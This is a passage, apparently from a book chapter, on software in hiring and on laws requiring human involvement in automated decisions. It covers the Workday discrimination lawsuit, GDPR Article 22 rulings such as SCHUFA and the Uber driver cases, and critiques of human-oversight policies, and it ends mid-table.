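Austria's employment service never scored jobseekers nationally, but many employers already use software to assess applicants. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that more than half of American firms use AI tools in recruitment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) mentions surveys that put the share above 80%. The figure probably depends on which employers a survey covers. Both sources report that nearly all of the largest companies use such tools.

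Hiring usually has four steps, and software does something different at each.

| Step | What software may do | What people usually still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sifting applications | Grade or rank them against the job advertisement, and in some systems reject them | Decide which ones to read |
| Testing | Turn answers to a questionnaire into a score | Decide how much the score counts |
| Interviewing | Record answers to set questions or hold the conversation, and sometimes rate the answers | Watch or read the interview and judge it |
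| Choosing | Supply the earlier scores | Make the offer |

Most applicants are eliminated before the final stage of hiring. In 2024 employers received over 356 million applications through the software company Workday and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Even when a manager chooses freely among five finalists, software may have largely determined who those finalists are.

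### A test with three results

The classic study of managers who overrule a hiring score is *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015, revised 2017). It examined 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service work. The researchers could not name the job, but it resembled data entry, marking standardised tests or answering phones in a call centre.

Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their computer skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour in work situations. The company that sold the test had compared earlier applicants' answers with how they later performed. Its algorithm rated 48% of applicants green (the best result), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the colour but let them hire whoever they preferred.

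The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. That made sense for these firms, which paid for several weeks of training but lost one in six new workers within a month and half within about 99 days.

The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it while allowing for the site, the month and the state of the local job market. They had data on nearly 266,000 hires, two-thirds of them from before the test. In the fullest analysis, people hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. Among those who left before the data ended, the gain was about 14%. For someone who would otherwise have stayed 99 days, that is roughly two to three and a half more weeks. The chance of staying a year rose by 7.5 percentage points.

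The gain seemed to grow over time, perhaps because managers needed practice using the scores. Other employers might gain less, since these 15 firms had chosen to buy the test and presumably expected it to help.

The colours predicted who would stay much better than who would work fast. The firms recorded output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and among these, green, yellow and red workers produced about the same amount. A firm that wanted its most capable recruits to move up or move on would have needed a test designed to predict something other than how long they would stay.

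### What happened when managers overruled it

A manager who hires a yellow applicant over a green one may have noticed something in the interview that the questionnaire missed. The manager may also just like the yellow applicant, or be a confident but poor judge of people. The data did not record managers' reasons, so Hoffman and colleagues had to infer them from the results.

They counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant ahead of another with a better colour rating, then divided the total by the number of exceptions possible. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. The yellow applicant was hired ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. If the manager had hired both yellows, each would have gone ahead of three greens, making six. The exception rate is two out of six, or 33%. The average in the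 data was 22%, so managers often used their discretion.

The researchers reasoned that good private information and bias both lead managers to make more exceptions to the test, but that good information improves their hires and bias makes them worse. Managers with high exception rates hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar test scores to those of other managers, which suggests that they weren't overruling the test only when they knew better. The researchers found no sign that these workers made up for leaving sooner by producing more.

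The main weakness is that the data show hires but not job offers. If all the green applicants turn a job down and the manager then hires a yellow one, the records show an exception the manager never chose. An unattractive job could cause both more refusals and shorter stays. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared managers at the same site, who were offering much the same job, and ran further checks. Some of the apparent exceptions probably still weren't the managers' choice.

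The result concerns managers who often overrule the test, so it does not show that every exception was a mistake or that a firm should forbid them all. The number of overrides was informative here, although it could not separate the better bail judges from the worse ones. The researchers mention that a firm could limit how many exceptions each manager may make. Managers could then still act on an important fact that the test missed, but they would have to be selective about which cases deserve an exception.

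### Letting software ask the questions

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews from both groups and decided whom to hire.

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and more of them started work and stayed in the job.

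The increase in offers shows only that recruiters liked more of what they saw, and making more offers may itself explain some of the increase in starts and retention. The productivity finding is more persuasive. A firm that hires more people from the same pool would normally expect the extra ones to be a little worse, but the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive than the others. The recruiters seem to have found good applicants they would otherwise have missed.

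The interview transcripts suggest why. The AI's interviews were more structured and more alike, though it still responded to what each applicant said, and such interviews tended to collect more information relevant to hiring. When a firm spreads thousands of interviews across many recruiters, some forget questions or drift off topic, so an applicant's chances depend partly on which recruiter they get. The AI removed some of this noise before a recruiter made any judgement.

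In the experiment, a machine therefore gathered the information and people made the decision. A good interview turns private information into recorded facts that a recruiter can weigh and a colleague can check. But someone who reads the interview afterwards can't ask why the applicant hesitated over a question. That loss was evidently smaller than the gain in this experiment, at least for job offers, retention and productivity.

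### Talking to a camera

In other automated interviews, there is no conversation, and the applicant records answers to set questions and submits them through a website. In an experiment that began in April 2024, Avery and colleagues advertised real jobs in the United States for programmers, web designers and online content creators. They received 3,296 applications and randomly divided the applicants into groups. Most had to record an audio or video interview. A smaller group was offered a live online interview, and a control group could continue without one.

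More than half the applicants who would otherwise have continued dropped out when they had to record an interview. The share who continued was 45 percentage points lower than in the control group, compared with 17 points lower for live interviews. These figures imply that about 85% continued with no interview, 68% with a live one and 40% with a recorded one. The live group had only 94 people, so its figure could be off by about ten points either way, but the gap between 68% and 40% is too large to be due to chance.

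Recorded interviews deterred some highly qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. In a separate experiment with over 600 people interested in such jobs, participants thought that recorded interviews were less fair and that employers invite more candidates to them, so each candidate faces more competition. The belief about competition is quite reasonable, because an extra recorded interview costs the employer almost nothing, so an invitation is a weak sign of interest.

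An employer that looked only at the interviews it received might not notice this loss, because it would have recordings and a ranking but no information about what the missing applicants would have said.

The researchers then had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool, which most Fortune 100 companies use, rate the same 1,019 recorded interviews. They looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn 12 months after the application. The AI's ratings were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a job and how senior it was.

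The recruiters' ratings varied with the time of day, as did the accuracy of those ratings. An applicant's first answer influenced how recruiters rated the later ones, and recruiters bunched their scores together, which made it harder to separate strong applicants from average ones. The AI spread its scores more widely and judged each answer more independently. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's ratings than on the recruiters' shortlists, and the share of people from under-represented racial minorities (mainly Black and Hispanic in this sample) was over 7 points higher.

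This is good evidence that tired people are bad at rating hundreds of recordings, but weaker evidence about interviewing, because the recruiters could not speak to the applicants, which is the main advantage a human interviewer has. The bail judges who decided from a written report before the hearing were in a similar position.

The experiment measured success by whether a person found a senior job within a year. That depends on what other employers think of the person, which is not the same as being good at the work. Some of those employers may have used the same AI tool. If they did, its ratings predicted success partly because they influenced who was hired. The experiment can't rule this out, and the tool is popular enough among large companies that this is more than a remote possibility.

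### The people nobody hired

Avery and colleagues could follow people whether or not a particular employer had hired them, but the other two studies measured retention and productivity only for people who got the job. At the firms Hoffman studied, managers hired an average of 19% of the applicants in each pool, so most applicants had no later performance to measure. This is the selective labels problem from the bail studies. It also affects employers, because they can learn only from the people they hired when they update their tests.

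An employer could hire a few low-scoring applicants at random to find out whether its test was rejecting good workers, much as Eva used some of its tests on travellers with low estimated infection rates. Few managers would want to justify those hires to the department that had to train them. Interviewing some low scorers would cost less and still reveal some of the test's mistakes.

The job market can also correct hiring mistakes. If one firm rejects a good applicant, another may hire that person. This works only if the firms make different mistakes.

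### When many employers share a model

Suppose 1,000 suitable people each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 30% of them. The table shows how many people get no offers.

| How the employers decide | Wrong rejections in total | People whom all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent reviewers | 3,000 | 0.006 |
| Ten reviewers with a common prejudice | 3,000 | 35 |
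| Two independent models, with five employers using each | 3,000 | 90 |
| One shared model | 3,000 | 300 |

If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is 0.3 to the power of ten, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use one model that gives the person the same answer each time, the chance is 30%. No employer would notice the difference, because each still wrongly rejects 300 people. Independent reviewers spread the rejections over almost everyone, and the average applicant gets seven offers. With the shared model, 700 people get ten offers each and 300 get none.

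Human reviewers are not really independent, so the first row makes them look better than they are. The second row assumes that 100 of the 1,000 people have something that most reviewers dislike, such as a long career gap. Each reviewer rejects 90% of those 100 people and about 23% of the rest. The overall rate of wrong rejections is still 30%, but every reviewer now rejects about 35 of the same people. A prejudice that most reviewers hold can therefore shut people out without any software, though in this example it shuts out far fewer than a shared model does.

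A better model only partly solves the problem. If the shared model wrongly rejected 10% of suitable people, the total number of wrong rejections would fall from 3,000 to 1,000, a large improvement for the employers and for most applicants. Yet 100 people would still have no offers, compared with almost none under the less accurate but independent reviewers. Someone who cares only about the number of mistakes should choose the model, but there is reason to hesitate if the tenth rejection does more harm than the first.

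Real hiring software is less uniform than in the last row. A tool that compares an application with a job advertisement can give the same person a high grade for one job and a low grade for another, and employers differ in how much they rely on the grade. One widely used model also has an advantage over thousands of private opinions, because a single audit could find a fault that affects everyone and a single correction could fix it. That is roughly how the liver score's mistake with cancer patients was found. But this requires someone outside the company to be able to test the model, and rejected applicants usually do not even know that one was used.

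### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for over 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software, beginning in 2017, and that all of them turned him down. Some of the rejections came within hours. Mobley is Black and over 40, and has depression and anxiety. He sued Workday in a federal court in California in February 2023, and other applicants have joined him.

The applicants' main claim is disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, regardless of intent. They have to identify the practice, show the disadvantage and show that the practice caused it. The judge rejected a separate claim that Workday had meant to discriminate.

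The applicants allege that Workday's software learns which candidates are desirable from an employer's existing staff, so it would recommend more young people to a company with a young workforce. They also say the software can infer characteristics a candidate has not disclosed, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) explains. Years of experience can reveal age, a gap in employment can suggest illness, and the name of a college can suggest race. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

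Workday disputes the claim about training data. It says its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. But a tool that leaves out race or age can still harm a protected group, as the American algorithm for choosing patients for extra care showed.

A run of 100 rejections is weaker evidence that a shared model is responsible than it may seem. If every application had the average chance of success on Workday's platform, about one in 13, fewer than one person in 2,500 would fail 100 times in a row. But chances vary a great deal, and someone with a 2% chance at each job would have about a 13% chance of failing every time. Millions of people use the platform. Both a shared model and applying for unsuitable jobs can produce long runs of rejection, and telling them apart requires examining many applicants together.

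### Who rejected the applicants?

Workday's central defence is that employers make the decisions. Its customers can switch the AI features on or off, and their own recruiters choose whom to reject.

In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, who had allegedly handed it part of the traditional work of hiring. Lin distinguished Workday's software from tools that only apply an employer's own rules. For example, if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and ignored the older ones, the maker of the spreadsheet would not be liable. Workday's software allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

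Lin developed the point in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). One of the features at issue, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application and shows the employer how well they match, with a result such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend anyone, apparently because its software could not reject applicants without some employer involvement. Lin replied that the claim did not depend on automatic rejection, and that an applicant rated "low" might count as having been refused a recommendation.

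The applicants suing Workday may only need to show that its software played a part in the decisions, even if a recruiter made the final choice, whereas the families suing UnitedHealth have to show that nH Predict made the decisions. This lower standard of proof seems closer to how hiring works. With a pool of 260 applications, the average at Hoffman's firms, a recruiter who makes every decision personally may still open the "strong" ones first and fill the job without looking at most of the applicants.

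The order of 16 May 2025 let the age claim go forward for a collective, a group that people must sign up to join. The collective covers people aged 40 or over who applied from 24 September 2020 onwards and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

The order's only direct consequence was that the court would send out notices inviting people to join the case. It did not find that Workday had discriminated, and at this early stage the applicants needed little more than plausible allegations of a common policy. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, which could mean hundreds of millions of potential plaintiffs. Lin rejected the objection, noting that the definition would exclude many of them and that a large number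 of alleged victims was no reason to keep them uninformed.

### The notices and rulings of 2026

More than 15,000 people joined the Workday lawsuit by the deadline, which was 7 March 2026 according to *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from the applicants' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, had supported the applicants' argument that those laws covered Workday. But in April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to cut back on disparate impact cases, and the commission has since given them low priority. Private individuals can still bring them, so lawsuits like Mobley's now matter more.

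On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that the applicants could also use California's anti-discrimination law, even if they lived elsewhere and had applied for jobs in other states. They had alleged that Workday designed and ran the software from its Californian headquarters. Speakers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, stress that the judge treated Workday as potentially liable for its own conduct when it performs hiring functions for employers. That could affect other companies that sell screening tools.

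Lin also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software disadvantages people with disabilities by picking up signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

### Workday's latest reply

On 14 September 2026 the applicants asked the court to certify nationwide classes for claims of discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings.

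Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says the applicants object to three different features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and which each employer configures for itself. It also says that for the great majority of the 15,000 people in the collective, there is no evidence that the AI features assessed them. If Workday is right, its software is much further from a single shared model than the applicants suggest.

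Workday also compares the outcomes described in the applicants' own statements. They describe applying to 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the features and nearly 500 that had not, and they report rejection or silence from both groups. This suggests that most of the rejections had nothing to do with the disputed features, but it is poor evidence that the features are harmless. Most applications fail at any employer, so a list of failed applications would look much the same for both groups even if the software somewhat reduced older applicants' chances.

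A better test would follow employers over time, as Hoffman and colleagues did with the job test. If the share of older applicants who got an interview fell each time an employer switched a feature on, and did not fall at employers that left it off, that would suggest the feature was putting older applicants at a disadvantage. But the data Workday handed over contain no ages, and the applicants' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin had suggested using graduation dates as a stand-in for age when deciding whom to notify. They might work here too, although some older applicants leave them off their CVs to avoid revealing their age.

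Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, applicants could still continue individually, but each would have to find out whether a particular employer had switched on the software, what result it gave and whether a recruiter ever read the application.

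## What the law counts as a human decision

Workday's main defence is that employers' recruiters, not its software, reject the applicants. Similar arguments come up across the European Union, where the law restricts important decisions made without real human involvement. European courts have therefore had to decide how much a person must do for a decision to count as human.

### What Article 22 restricts

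Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes about someone without human involvement, whether or not it profiles the person, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police work.

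An organisation may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automation must provide suitable safeguards of its own. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

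The law therefore gives people two roles. If someone takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply. If the decision is automated under one of the exceptions, a person becomes involved only when somebody objects. The first arrangement is attractive to an organisation that wants to avoid the restrictions, especially if a quick look at the computer's answer counts as taking part.

### When the score is already the decision

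SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the result to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

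In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) did not accept that this put the score outside Article 22. The court considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The regulation does not define "decision", and the judges thought the word broad enough to cover calculating a score. A computer had plainly produced the score. The effect was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the result. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was poor.

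The score was therefore itself an automated decision, even if a bank employee later signed the refusal. It was unlawful, whether or not anyone had complained, unless one of the exceptions applied.

The judges were also worried about a gap in the law that would have left OQ unable to get an explanation she had a right to. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank generally could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

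Commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied heavily on the German court's description of what banks do. The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so national courts have to look at how people use each score, as the Austrian judges later did with the jobseeker algorithm. A company that sells scores may therefore not know whether Article 22 applies to it until it finds out how its customers use them.

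Agreement alone would be a poor measure of reliance, as the Wisconsin bail trial showed. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a poor score because its staff would have refused them anyway. A better test is how often a different score would have changed the decision, but few organisations collect the evidence needed to measure this.

### What the explanation must contain

In another case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found, through an automated assessment, that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

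An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The agency sent nothing more, and Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling. Another court then appointed an expert, who thought that to check the calculation CK needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

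In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. The agency had to explain itself more clearly than it had, but it did not have to provide all the mathematics the expert wanted. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

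The invented Austrian jobseeker from the earlier example shows what such an explanation could do. Her chance of finding work was 61%, below the 66% needed for the high group. It would have been 64% without the deduction for looking after a child, and 67% without both that deduction and the one for being a woman. If the employment office had wrongly recorded that she had a child, she could correct the record. If all the facts were right, she would understand the result better but have no error to point to. She would then need somebody with the authority to consider what the formula had left out.

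A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access if disclosure would reveal a business secret, but the judges held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

This right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions. An organisation that persuades a court that its staff make the decisions may therefore also avoid having to explain the score to the person concerned.

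### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The fullest court test of nominal human review came in April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had permanently closed for alleged fraud. Three of them worked in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber & Ola found to violate drivers' rights*. Closing an account ended the driver's contract and the income from it.

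Uber said that people had made these decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, describes the process. Software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team in Kraków, Poland, then examined each case. Internal protocols required them to consider facts besides the software's signal before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

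A lower court had accepted this account in 2021. As EU Law Analysis (2021) explains, Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the team. The first ruling is therefore little evidence of how good the review was.

On appeal, the judges wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done. Uber did not explain how they had influenced the decisions about three of the drivers, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the reviewers had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The three dismissals were therefore solely automated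 and broke Article 22.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened. Uber's opponents did not dispute that the interview took place.

An interview is a sensible thing to look for. A driver may be able to explain an odd route or a series of cancelled trips with facts that were unavailable to the software, and a reviewer who never speaks to the driver has little such information to add. But an interview can be a formality if the interviewer has already decided or has no authority to clear anyone. The missing figures would have been stronger evidence. If the Kraków team had cleared, say, 30 of every 100 drivers the software flagged, it could hardly have been approving the software's results automatically.

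The three drivers won a right to information about the decisions, and Uber's claim of trade secrecy did not justify withholding all of it. The court did not find that the drivers were innocent. In October 2023 a court imposed a penalty of €584,000 on Uber for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, CNIL. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the Dutch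 authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and that no court has yet given a final decision.

Another dispute concerns decisions made too often for anyone to review each one. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation acting for drivers claims that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. Having a person check every decision would not be a realistic remedy, so if the claim succeeds, Uber would probably have to change how the software sets pay.

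### A stricter rule for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with dismissals more directly: a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for consent or for decisions necessary for a contract. It also covers temporary suspensions like those Uber's systems had imposed.

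The directive requires platforms to give the people who oversee their systems the training and authority to override automated decisions, and bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that its care coordinators lacked this protection. A worker who is suspended or dismissed must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, can ask for a review, and should get an answer within two weeks.

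Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so a driver in a country that has missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive's ban on automated dismissals against a platform, though the driver can still use the GDPR. The European Commission can take a late government to court, but this is slow and does not restore the driver's account.

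Courts will still have to decide how much a person must do for a decision to count as human. An employee who approves 200 suspensions in an hour is barely making decisions. The Amsterdam judges' demand for evidence would be a good place to start.

### Oversight duties in the EU and looser rules in Britain

The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies design and use systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, public benefits, credit scoring and policing. A developer must make it possible for people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The Act also requires measures that help overseers stay aware of automation bias. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

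The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a significant decision about them, even if a person makes the final choice. This would fill much of the gap that the GDPR leaves when staff are involved in a decision.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the main high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties concern what an overseer is able to do, so a hospital or police force could meet them with a well-trained person and a working override button without knowing whether that person's overrides improve anything.

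Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *What if Article 22 doesn’t apply to our processing?*, and Articles 22A to 22D have replaced the old article in British law, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must still tell people about the decision, and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it.

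The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data. The Transplant Benefit Score uses health records, so the looser rule would not apply if a court treated its ranking as a solely automated decision.

The new British law defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, and ministers can make further rules about what counts as meaningful. The law moves most of the protection to after the decision. That may be enough for someone refused a phone contract, but it helps much less when a person loses their income while waiting for an answer.

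### American laws about who may refuse care

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but several states regulate decisions by health insurers. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide that care is medically unnecessary. An insurer's AI may not refuse, delay or change care on that ground. The tool must also take account of the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data.

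Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making any part of a decision to refuse care. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's wording comes closest to addressing the problem described by the families suing UnitedHealth, who say physicians sign refusals that a coordinator has already prepared.

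These laws would do little for the families, because federal law largely overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. They also change little where clinicians already sign the refusals, unless someone checks how those clinicians decide.

California has gone further in regulations under its general privacy law. These cover automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and healthcare, and businesses must comply from January 2027. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. As written, Uber's protocols might have satisfied this definition because they told the reviewers to look at other facts, but a regulator would again need to find out whether the reviewers did so.

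### Officials who let someone else decide

English courts dealt with a similar problem long before anyone used risk scores. When Parliament gives discretion to an official, the official may not delegate the decision without authority, or follow a policy so rigidly that the facts of an individual case could not change the result. Lawyers call the second fault fettering discretion.

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused a company permission to extract gravel from farmland because his policy was to refuse such requests unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision, although the housing minister had signed it. An official who always follows a score is in much the same position, since the score's designers are in effect making the decision.

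A large authority may have a policy, even one amounting to a rule, if it remains willing to listen to "anyone with something new to say". The House of Lords held this in 1970, when it accepted the Board of Trade's refusal to give British Oxygen a grant. The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the board did not pay for items costing less than £25. An official could therefore lawfully follow a score in nearly every case, as long as a person with unusual facts could get a real hearing. This seems a better test than a minimum number of overrides, which would encourage officials to make exceptions just to reach it.

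Legislatures can remove the requirement. A 1998 British law allows a computer to make social security decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. The principle also applies mainly to public bodies, so it would not have helped Uber's drivers or applicants rejected by private employers.

Requiring a human mental process does not always protect the individual either. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer had received a computer-generated letter that seemed to offer to cancel most of the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid the lump sum, but the tax office then said it had sent the letter by mistake. Most of the judges held that he could not hold the office to the letter, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to cancel the interest, and so there had been no decision.

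### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a person can usefully check an algorithm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents that required or recommended such checks, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. The documents seldom cited evidence that human oversight works. Those that mentioned research on how people use algorithms usually included reservations, particularly about people relying too much on the algorithm's advice.

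Green argues that most evidence shows people can't reliably do what the policies require of them. He thinks the policies make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and answer every objection by pointing to the person with the final say. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame a caseworker who had no part in choosing or designing the system.

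The Austrian employment service's experience supports this argument. The service won its last court case because of its plans for advisers, without evidence that their corrections helped jobseekers. Even an excellent adviser could not have fixed the doubtful assumption about who gains most from expensive courses, because that was a matter of policy.

The bail studies also partly support Green. Most judges did worse than the algorithm, but a few did better. These results are a reason to find out which reviewers help and under what conditions, but they are weaker support for the view that oversight can never work.

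Green does not want to leave decisions to algorithms. He proposes that an agency should justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that it suits the task and that the planned human oversight improves decisions. The agency would have to publish this justification and get public approval before using the algorithm. In his view, adding a human reviewer should not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates basic rights or is untrustworthy.

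A Dutch court stopped a system called SyRI without relying on who made each decision. SyRI combined government data to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. According to Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, the District Court of The Hague ruled in 2020 that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the law revealed too little about how the system worked. The court found it unnecessary to decide whether SyRI's risk reports were automated decisions under Article 22. The ruling protected everyone the system might have flagged, including people who would never have known to complain.

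Public approval also has weaknesses. Voters may be content with a system that treats defendants or people claiming benefits harshly, and an agency can write a persuasive justification for a poor tool. But it is hard to object to requiring evidence before a tool is used.

### What a named decision-maker adds

The best reply to Green is that accuracy is only one reason to want a person in charge. Italy's regional administrative court for Lazio took this view to an extreme in September 2019, after software had sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. According to Biber, the court ruled that software could only assist officials and never fully replace their inquiry and judgement, even if it worked perfectly.

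Taken literally, the court's view would rule out some good systems. A perfect procedure for placing teachers would be worth having, and few teachers would prefer a worse post just because an official chose it. The narrower argument for bail hearings is more persuasive and applies here too. It holds that a person harmed by a mistake needs reasons and somebody who can correct it. OQ could not get the reasons from SCHUFA or the lender, and three of the Uber drivers received messages that did not specify what they had done wrong.

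A reviewer who corrects five mistakes in every 1,000 decisions and introduces five new ones leaves the error rate unchanged. But if the reviewer has to give reasons, everyone affected has something specific to challenge, and an appeal body can correct some of the remaining mistakes. A study that measured only the reviewer's accuracy would miss this benefit.

That benefit depends on the reviewer having enough time and authority to answer for the decision. Putting a junior employee's name on a refusal gives the person refused someone to blame, but that employee may not be the one responsible. A member of the Kraków team could be responsible for failing to call a driver, but managers were responsible for the fraud rules, the staffing and the decision to close accounts without an interview. It would be fairer to name one person who answers for the individual case and another who answers for the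 system.

People can sometimes be given reasons and a right to appeal without a person making the first decision. For a €10 phone contract, an automated refusal with a clear explanation and a quick human review on request would probably be enough. It would not be enough for a dismissal or a refusal of nursing care, where much of the harm happens before any review. Reviews on request also help only those who ask for them, and few patients appeal when an American insurer refuses to pay.

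## What people add once an algorithm has given its answer

Laws on automated decisions mostly require a person to take part, but that person may not improve the decision. The seven systems described so far give people very different opportunities to do so.

| System | What it predicts | Who may depart from the answer | How often they do | What departing costs them | What a mistake can cost the person judged |
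|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant Benefit Score | Extra life within five years | Surgeons, who may refuse a liver but not redirect it | Often: about 45% of livers did not go to a patient the score had named | Their patient keeps waiting | Their life, or the chance of surgery |
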